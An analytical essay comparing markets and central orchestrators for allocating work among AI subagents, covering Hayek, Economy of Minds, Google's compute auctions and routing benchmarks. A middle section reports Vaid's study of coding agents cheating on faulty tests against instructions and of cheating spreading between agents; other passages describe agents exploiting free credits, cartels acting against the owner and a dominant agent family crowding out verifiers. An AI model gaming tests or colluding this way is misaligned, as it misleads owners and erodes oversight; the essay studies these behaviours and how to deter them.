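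### What happened when Baum and Durdanovic broke the rules

Suppose a system creates 10 credits for every new agent. An agent can then copy itself and sell the unchanged task to the copy, which overbids by paying all 10 credits. The agent grows rich, makes more copies and sells to them too. If the agent has to give each copy the 10 credits from its own balance, the sale only returns its own money.

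Baum and Durdanovic found that Hayek's agents exploited any source of free credits, including several created by programming errors, and stopped cooperating on the task. Hayek also taxed agents about a millionth of a credit for each instruction they ran, to discourage slow programs. When the tax was too high, the population collapsed into essentially random programs.

To test ownership, they let bidders win at random, with chances proportional to their bids, as some researchers had recommended for Holland's systems. If an agent that values the task at 12 credits bids that much against a hundred agents bidding 3 each, it wins less than 4 per cent of the time. If it already owns the task, it will probably have to sell for 3. Its profits are then a poor measure of its work.

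The main test was a puzzle in which agents had to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving blocks among three other stacks. They earned a reward only if they declared the copy finished and it was correct. Hayek started with random programs and a built-in function that counted correctly placed blocks. Its best run solved almost 90 per cent of puzzles with 200-block stacks, in which hundreds of agents acted one after another. When winners were chosen at random, no run solved puzzles with more than six blocks, even with the counting function.

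The comparison is convincing because only the way of choosing the winner changed. The evidence on free credits is weaker, since Baum and Durdanovic describe those collapses without giving scores. The counting function also accounted for much of Hayek's performance. Without it, Hayek reached about 50 blocks, though a neural network with the function managed only about eight.

Hayek made less progress on other puzzles. It solved 80 per cent of Rubik's cubes scrambled with 20 quarter-turns, but only 40 per cent of those scrambled with 30. It also solved 15 of the 40 puzzles in Rush Hour, a game about moving cars out of a traffic jam, though never more than nine in one run. Progress stopped when the next useful program was too long to find by random changes, a problem that accurate accounting doesn't solve because it can only reward good subagents that already exist.

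New agents often made Hayek fail, so it performed better whenever the researchers stopped creating them. An owner that selects subagents by wealth could also stop creating new ones before an important job.

### Language models that earn or disappear

*Economy of Minds*, published in June 2026, applies Baum's approach to language models. All its agents run on the same model, and each has one set of instructions for deciding when to act and another for acting. At every step, the agents that decide to act bid against one another. Each winner pays the previous winner, as in Holland's bucket brigade, and the first winner pays the system.

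Agents also pay rent at intervals, and the system removes those that run out of credits. It makes new agents by slightly changing the instructions of rich agents (exploitation) or by rewriting the instructions of failed or poor ones to correct their mistakes (exploration). A new agent bids slightly more than its strongest competitor, so it always wins the first auction it enters and gets a trial.

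The agents were deliberately limited. In mathematics they could write only short answers, and in financial research each had one of four tools. The table compares them with agents that could do the whole task:

| Task | *Economy of Minds* | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 57.0% best, 43.9% mean | 51.9%, one unrestricted agent |
| Financial research | 60.0% after training | 45.0%, one agent with all the tools |
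| Scientific research | 20.0% best, 8.5% mean | 5.0% best, 1.8% mean, self-improving agents |
| Chip design (energy × delay; lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1, one agent with the same model |
| Cost of moving data between clouds (lower is better) | $657 best, $673 mean | $930, a program that evolves code |

The populations clearly improved from their starting scores of 15.9 per cent in mathematics and 45.0 per cent in finance. Their advantage over single agents is less certain. In mathematics, only the population's best score beat the single agent's, which was a published figure rather than a result from the same experiment. In finance, the population led by three questions on a 20-question test.

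The researchers then changed the payments. Mean accuracy in mathematics fell from 43.9 per cent to 41.8 when they multiplied the rent by ten, to 39.0 when they cut rewards to a fifth, and to 40.9 when they quadrupled them. These drops are small enough that chance may explain some of them. Removing whole parts of the system from the financial test had larger effects:

| Version | Mean score | Best score |
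|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| No auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| No altered copies of rich agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No repaired versions of failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Auctions mattered least, adding 4.5 points, or less than one question out of 20. The mean halved when the system could only copy wealthy subagents and not repair failed ones. This suggests that most of the benefit came from rewriting instructions after mistakes, which an orchestrator could do without bidding.

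### Rent, free credits and fixed bids

Rent can remove a subagent that the owner needs only occasionally. Suppose a security checker makes a profit of 5 credits, before rent, on one job in every 20. At a rent of 0.2 credits per job, it pays 4 credits over 20 jobs and survives. At 0.3, it pays 6 and eventually disappears, although its work is as useful as before.

Hayek's main tax fell only on the computing an agent did, which takes less from rarely used specialists than a fixed tax would. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* notes that earlier versions also charged a small fixed tax to remove useless agents. A fixed charge is easier to justify in *Economy of Minds*, because every agent calls the language model at every step just to decide whether to bid.

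*Economy of Minds* also departs from Baum's first rule. Its rules give each new agent a starting balance without taking it from the parent or anyone else. Because a newcomer deliberately outbids its rivals, it may pay more than the task is worth, and the agent that acted before it collects the difference. An agent could stay rich this way while newcomers keep failing.

The system limits this problem by deleting any agent that goes bankrupt during a task, restoring the survivors' earlier balances and running the task again. This cancels the bankrupt agent's payments on the current task but not on earlier ones. The experiments did not compare free credits with an arrangement in which parents pay, so they don't show how much the free credits matter.

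The researchers also added an agent with all four tools to the financial specialists to test whether a generalist would take over. The generalist multiplied briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, then shrank back to a single agent, while two groups of specialists grew to between five and eight members each. Its instructions had accumulated broad warnings about every part of the job, while the specialists' instructions had become more exact about their own tools.

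This result comes from one kind of task, and the agents could not bid strategically because each agent's bid stayed fixed after it entered. A generalist could not, for example, bid low when it had no rivals or raise its bid to drive a specialist out. The researchers tried letting the language models choose their bids, but the fixed rule worked best. Baum had earlier found that adjustable bids could produce speculative bubbles.

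Bankruptcy doesn't reliably remove groups that cooperate against the owner's interest either. *Economy of Minds* proves that an agent that keeps bidding more than it earns eventually goes broke. But payments between members of a cartel cancel out, so the group can survive as long as it breaks even with everyone else, and it may even become a monopoly.

A family of agents can dominate without collusion. In one scientific run, descendants of a single agent handled nine of the eleven successful tasks. Their instructions had come to include checks that separate verifiers used to make, so the verifiers acted less often. This saved steps, but a flaw in the family's checks would affect most of the work, and fewer agents outside the family would be there to notice it.

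### Whether refusing payment stops cheating

Baum's rules would not have protected the testers in the opening example, because nobody created credits or took another agent's property. The owner paid for faults that weren't real. Detecting cheating and refusing to pay for it may not be enough, because other subagents may already have seen how the cheat works.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how cheating spreads among coding agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected the wrong answer, so a correct program failed. The instructions told agents not to write code specially for the tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Some agents also saw a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with each program labelled as accepted or rejected.

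The agents in this experiment had no credits, bids or prices, and they lost nothing from a rejection. The experiment can therefore show what happens when agents see a rejected cheat, but not whether losing income would deter them from cheating.

Working alone, 7 per cent of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated. In teams, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented copying. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. In another test, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated.

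Some of those 59 might have cheated anyway. Among Luna agents that saw an empty record, the cheating rate ranged from zero to 44 per cent across Vaid's experiments. It was higher when the instructions said the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. The audit result is stronger evidence because the agents saw the same cheat and only the note about it changed.

Vaid suggests two reasons for the copying. Acceptance looks like permission, which explains why the label matters. The record also contains working code that passes a test no honest program can pass, and the code stays there even after a rejection. In a market for half-finished work, the next bidders would also see the cheat, even if its author earned nothing.

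Withholding payment from subagents caught cheating also leaves honest ones no better off. Suppose accepted work pays 10 credits and the reviewer misses one cheat in 172. Cheating then earns about 0.06 credits on average, while honestly reporting that the test is faulty earns nothing. Paying 1 credit for each correct report would make honesty more profitable than cheating, provided the owner checks the reports.

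Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A market that paid only for passing the visible tests would give subagents that behaved this way no income, charge them rent and eventually delete them. It would keep the subagents that cheated, whether or not they cared about credits.

Cheating can also spread faster than bankruptcy removes it. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of the others that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent within three rounds. The cheating did not always last, however. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. Agents can also pick up a cheat from a library of finished work, as research agents did in The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told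 not to cheat. 14% did anyway* (2026).

Replacing a subagent may help if the new one starts without the old conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, 39 per cent cheated. In both cases, the rate was 32 per cent if the first agent had seen an empty record. But a system that writes new instructions from a rich subagent's successes could pass on the cheat with the useful lessons.

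Warnings worked best before the system accepted a cheat. When an unlabelled record showed one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Once the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent cheated despite a warning. Vaid therefore recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. In a market, this means withholding payment until the work passes, so a subagent with a small balance would need enough credits to wait.

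## Whether a single owner needs a market

Many remedies for a failing market require the owner to do a planner's work, such as assigning subagents to servers, correcting their forecasts, entering its own bids where buyers are scarce, and testing work before paying for it. An owner that can do all this might do just as well by having an orchestrator allocate compute without bids.

The main argument for prices comes from Friedrich Hayek, who used it against the central planning of national economies. The short note *Duality between Knowledge Centralization and Market Completeness?* distinguishes two claims in his argument, that nobody can gather in one place all the knowledge a planner would need, and that nobody could compute the best plan from that knowledge anyway. Hayek added that people can't put some of what they know into words. In a market, each person acts on their own knowledge, and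 prices coordinate their actions.

Miller and Drexler applied this idea to software in 1988. In their design, the owners of machines charge programs for processor time and storage, each program passes its costs on to the programs it serves, and the final user pays the total. If the price of memory rises from 2 credits to 6 because the searcher needs it, the tester can move its files to disk without any information about the searcher.

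The argument for a market under a single owner works only if the subagents have useful information that the owner lacks, an orchestrator can't collect it in time, and a price conveys it more efficiently than a report would.

### What subagents know and their owner doesn't

An owner can inspect its subagents and test them as often as it likes. Fradkin and Krishnan reply that even a fully documented model is hard to predict, and that an agent also includes tools, surrounding software and stored information, which outsiders can't see. The second point is a good reason for a market between companies, but a single owner supplied all those parts itself.

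*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that even agents with a shared goal have private information, because observing it takes resources. This argument does apply to a single owner. Suppose the tester has read 200,000 tokens of a program and learned which parts break easily. The orchestrator could read the same text, but would have to pay for those tokens again.

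*Why Coase needs Hayek*, a post by Krishnan, adds that copies of one model diverge as they read different material and store different memories. He expects markets to become necessary once models keep learning as they work.

However, the tester can tell the orchestrator which parts break easily. A fifty-word description of them would inform more decisions than a bid of 12 credits. In an open market, the tester might hide this information or charge for it, but an owner can order its subagents to share what they find.

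Some information may be hard to put into words, such as a model's estimate of how likely it is to succeed. A bid could convey that estimate, but so could a stated probability, which the owner can request without holding an auction. Either number is only as good as the model's self-assessment.

### Whether an orchestrator can keep up

Central control causes delays. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) describes main agents that sit idle until their subagents report back. It proposes replacing the main agent with a shared queue and a shared record. Subagents take tasks from the queue when they are free and post their findings to the record for the others to use. This removes the bottleneck without prices. A slow orchestrator is therefore a reason to decentralise, but not necessarily to hold auctions, which cause their own delays while subagents prepare bids.

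### What prices leave out

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) lists weaknesses of both central planning and prices. Planners can suffer from measurement errors, lost local knowledge, dishonest reports, delay, political pressure and wrong models of the system. Political pressure hardly applies to an orchestrator, but the other problems can. Prices don't automatically account for public goods, which benefit many users at once.

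Suppose an index of the program would cost 10 credits to make and save each of five subagents 3 credits. The index is worth making because it saves 15 credits in total, but no subagent would pay more than 3 for it, so nobody makes it unless something collects credits from all five. An orchestrator can order the index without collecting any payments.

### When a bid adds anything

Fradkin and Krishnan use a simple model to show where a market's advantage could come from. The owner can give a task to a cheap subagent or to a stronger, more expensive one. Before bidding, each subagent learns whether it can complete this particular task. Those that can do it ask for a payment equal to their costs, the others don't bid, and the owner picks the cheapest offer. The average value to the owner is then

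p₁(v − c₁) + (1 − p₁)p₂(v − c₂)

where v is the value of the finished task, p₁ and c₁ are the cheap subagent's chance of being able to do it and its cost, and p₂ and c₂ are the same for the stronger one.

Suppose a finished task is worth 10 credits. One subagent costs 1 credit and can do half of the tasks, while a stronger one costs 3 credits and can do 80 per cent. Whether one can do a given task is independent of whether the other can.

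| Rule | Tasks completed | Average cost | Average net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the cheap subagent | 50% | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Always use the stronger one | 80% | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Run both at once | 90% | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Try the cheap one, then the stronger one if it fails | 90% | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Market with perfect self-knowledge | 90% | 1.7 | 7.3 |

Fradkin and Krishnan proved that the market is always at least as good as the first three rules, which all ignore differences between tasks. Their proof doesn't cover trying one subagent after the other, an obvious choice for an orchestrator that can test the result. *ZEBRA* (2026), which studies how to divide a compute budget, cites FrugalGPT, a system that works this way and calls expensive models only when needed.

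In this example, trying the subagents in turn captures most of the market's gain without asking them anything. The market still saves the 0.8 credits per task that the orchestrator spends on failed attempts, but it is worse if bidding costs more than that. Retrying takes time, so knowing in advance which subagent to use is worth more when a deadline allows only one attempt.

No subagent can predict its own success perfectly. Fradkin and Krishnan argue that a bid only has to add something to what the owner already knows, but a little extra information may not change any decisions. Suppose only the cheap subagent forecasts whether it will succeed, and its "yes" or "no" is right 70 per cent of the time. After a "no", it still has a 30 per cent chance of success, and trying it first yields 5.5 credits on average, against 5.4 for starting with the stronger subagent. The orchestrator should therefore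 try the cheap subagent first whatever it forecasts, so the forecast adds nothing. The forecast starts to help at an accuracy of about 73 per cent, and at 90 per cent it adds 0.25 credits per task.

An orchestrator could also ask both subagents for forecasts and use them without an auction. With perfect forecasts, it would reach the same 7.3 credits. Payments help only if they make the forecasts more honest or accurate.

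MarketBench gives an idea of how much there is to gain from allocating tasks better. With good tools, GPT-5.2 alone solved 37 of the 50 tasks. Giving each task to a model that could solve it, if there was one, would have solved 42. A market or planner that used one model per task could therefore have added at most five, although it might also have saved compute by choosing models that need less of it.

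### Google's market for its own machines

Google is the best-documented case of a company running a market for its own computers. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters*, by Stokely, Winget and colleagues, went online in 2025 but cites nothing newer than 2008, so the auctions it describes probably took place around then. Stokely and colleagues argue that quotas set by hand work well in small, uniform systems but leave large ones with shortages in some places and surpluses in others.

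Google gave its engineering teams budget dollars to trade processors, memory and disk space in the company's computer clusters. A team could bid for a bundle, such as processors and memory in the same cluster, and list alternatives in other clusters. A program then ran a clock auction, which started from minimum prices and raised the price of every resource in short supply until demand no longer exceeded supply for any resource. All winners paid the same price per unit of a given resource. With about 100 bidders and 100 resources, the calculation took a few minutes.

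The minimum prices depended on how busy each cluster was. On one of the curves Google used, the minimum was about 2.7 times a resource's cost in the busiest clusters and 0.37 times in the least busy.

Google ran six auctions over several months. Most successful bids were for resources in quieter clusters, and most sales came from crowded ones. Some large teams sold their space in expensive clusters and moved. Others paid far more to stay, because moving would have meant re-engineering their software. The company would have had to guess how much work that would take, but the teams knew, which is the kind of scattered knowledge Hayek had in mind.

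Teams also learned to exploit the auctions. Some bid very low, expecting to win spare capacity that had no minimum price. Some sellers set asking prices near zero because they trusted competition to raise the final price. As prices in different clusters moved apart, teams found ways to profit from one auction to the next. Google responded with a new budgeting process meant to discourage hoarding and exaggerated requests.

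Stokely and colleagues measured how far winning bids were from the final price:

| Auction | Median gap | Average gap | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92% | 6.1% | 58.9% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 20.8% | 88.2% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 2.0% | 50.0% |

The typical bidder quickly learned to bid close to the market price, but a few extreme bids kept the average gap between bid and price high. A bid close to the price is also weak evidence of what the resource is worth to the bidder.

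Stokely and colleagues report better use of the machines but give no figures for the improvement and no comparison group. It is also unclear how much the bidding contributed. Google set the minimum prices itself to push teams towards quieter clusters, and the researchers note that when there are few bidders, the system becomes a list of fixed prices set by the operator. Fixed prices alone might have persuaded many of the same teams to move.

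The auctions sold long-term quotas to engineers, so the time spent bidding was small compared with what was at stake. Bidding time matters much more for a subagent that needs the next minute of processor time. The effort of moving is also easier to measure for a subagent. If it has to copy 40 gigabytes of files to another machine, the orchestrator can work out how long that will take.

### Why computing markets stayed rare

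Shneidman and colleagues found that systems researchers had mostly tried to keep machines busy, which clever scheduling can achieve without prices. A market becomes useful when there is too little compute for everyone, but its users then have to agree on a goal, such as producing the most total value or favouring small projects. Research communities had often avoided that discussion. An owner of subagents can set the goal more easily because it doesn't need anyone else's agreement.

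Bidders also had to predict their needs minutes or days in advance. A user who asked for too little got an allocation too small to be useful, and one who asked for too much was likely to lose to a more modest request. Shneidman and colleagues suggested a free test area where users could measure what their jobs needed.

Even users who knew their needs had trouble putting a value on them. Shneidman and colleagues asked, for example, what four hours of processor time is worth a week before a major conference deadline. Bundles are harder to value, since ten different resources can form 1,023 combinations. A language model could value every combination, but each valuation would use tokens and could be wrong.

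Markets inside software also create monopolies. Suppose one subagent holds the only copy of a large table, and each lookup uses 1 credit's worth of compute. Most callers would need 10 credits' worth to work out an answer themselves, so the holder charges 9. A caller that can work out the answer with 4 credits' worth does so instead of paying 9, which wastes 3 credits' worth of the system owner's compute. A second copy of the table would bring the price down but take up storage. The owner could instead remove this part of the market by making lookups free or merging the table with the programs that use it.

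For most of this history, programmers' time was also worth far more than the processor time a market could save. That reason is weaker now that AI systems write much of the code and language models can prepare their own bids, but the other problems remain. In 2017 Amazon stopped asking its cloud customers to bid for spare machines and began adjusting the price gradually itself, even though it cannot inspect those customers' budgets and plans.

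### Markets against planners

Direct comparisons between markets and planners are recent and mostly small. Fradkin and Krishnan found that their market solved more tasks than GPT-5.2 alone, then replaced the bidding with a central router. The router was a single call to GPT-5.2-pro, which assigned the work based on the tasks, the list of available models, hints about their costs and summaries of their reputations. The same six models did the work under the same limits.

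The router solved 27 of the 50 tasks, while the market solved 29 in one run and 23 in the other, so chance could explain the difference. But the router's result suggests that the market's original lead came from having several models available rather than from their bids.

Krishnan's post describes a test in which the market did better. The test compared three setups on 15 tasks, five each in coding, reasoning and synthesis. In the first, one strong model worked alone. In the planned version, a central model split each task among three workers, criticised the combined answer and revised it. In the market, three models bid for the whole task, a judge scored the result, and another model could try again after a failure.

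| Method | Average score out of 10 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 7.2 | $1.34 |
| One model | 7.2 | $1.69 |
| Planner with three workers | 6.7 | $5.33 |

The market was strongest on reasoning, scoring 7.1 against 5.1 for the single model and 5.2 for the planner. Much of that lead came from one probability problem that only the market solved. With five reasoning tasks, raising one score from 0 to 10 adds 2 points to the average, which equals the whole gap between the market and the single model. The market did worse on coding, where it failed to find a worker in 4 of its 15 runs.

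*Why Coase needs Hayek* attributes the market's success mainly to independent second attempts, but a planner can order those too. The planner in the paper's test had to split every task, including coding problems that needed one consistent design. Its high cost is therefore evidence against splitting every task, and weaker evidence against central control in general.

Central control did better in a test without prices. *Large Language Model Orchestration under Heterogeneous Preferences via Explicit Persona Inference* (2026) compared a central planner with agents that chose for themselves after reasoning about the others, using the same language model for both. Over five episodes, the independent agents lost 1.9 to 2.0 units of payoff compared with the best choices, while the centrally planned agents lost 0.6 to 0.75. This is evidence against relying on agents to predict each other without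 prices, but not against markets, because prices might have helped the independent agents coordinate.

### Designs that combine bids with a central program

Despite its title, *Markets, not planners*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, retains some central planning. Gemp and colleagues describe its design as a hierarchy of auctions in which contractors bid for a task and can then subcontract parts of it. Bidders estimate only their own costs, while a single model estimates the value of the work. This is easier for bidders than a market where they must also predict what their work will be worth to later buyers. But it still depends on cost estimates, which language models often get badly wrong.

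*IEMAS* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves even less to the bidders. A central program matches clients' requests to language-model agents. It learns from past jobs to predict how long each agent will take, what it will cost and how well it will do. It also keeps a copy of the last text each agent processed in a conversation, because an agent that has just handled the opening of a text can continue it at lower cost. The program then finds the set of matches with the highest total value minus cost.

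Each client pays the cost of its own request plus the value that other clients lose because of it, much as in Harris and colleagues' auction for places in a server's queue. Clients therefore have no reason to lie about how much they value their requests, but the design assumes that the agents' costs are reported truthfully because the central program can measure them.

Liu and colleagues compared IEMAS with four learned routers and random assignment. The table shows average cost on three sets of questions:

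| Test | IEMAS | Cheapest rival | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (conversations) | 6.94 | 9.53 | 27% lower |
| QuAC (long conversations) | 15.87 | 15.37 | 3% higher |
| HotpotQA (several facts per question) | 28.69 | 34.18 | 16% lower |

The paper's headline saving of 35 per cent was measured on CoQA, against a rival that was not the cheapest. On that test, agents could reuse stored text for 80 per cent of the input, compared with 53 per cent for the best of the other routers. Most of the saving therefore seems to come from sending a conversation back to the agent that already has it stored, which an orchestrator could do without payments.

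If one owner also controls the clients and knows how it wants to trade quality against speed, it can drop the payments from IEMAS, run the same matching program, and get the same allocation. The payments matter only when clients have a reason to misstate what they want.

### How strong the planners were

In most of these comparisons, the planner lacked something that the market had:

| Comparison | What the market used | What the planner used |
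|---|---|---|
| Fradkin and Krishnan | Forecasts and bids from each model | One call to a language model, without training |
| Krishnan's post | Whole tasks and second attempts | A fixed routine that split every task |
| Gemp and colleagues | Ratings from an assessor and trained bidding | Instructions alone |
| Liu and colleagues | Joint matching and a record of stored text | Routers that handled each request separately |

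Training can make a central planner stronger. *AOrchestra* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to direct subagents, and raised its score from 57.0 to 68.5 per cent. Part of the improvement came from using more compute, since the trained model made 56 per cent more attempts and cost $0.32 more per task. Even so, an untrained planner is a poor measure of the best that central control can do.

Letting the orchestrator reason before it acts can also improve performance substantially. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), an orchestrator with 8 billion parameters scored about 23 on GAIA, a test of general assistants, when it could reason at length. Its score was nearly the same whether its subagents had 1.7 billion or 32 billion parameters. Without lengthy reasoning, it scored between 7.9 and 13.3, and the size of the subagents mattered more. An owner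 with spare compute might therefore gain more from improving the orchestrator than from running an auction among the subagents.

*ZEBRA* lists other planners that these comparisons left out. Some train a controller to choose which model to call within a budget, and others use mathematical optimisation to select a team. A fair test would give one of these planners the same forecasts, past results and second attempts as the market, and count the compute each uses to make decisions.
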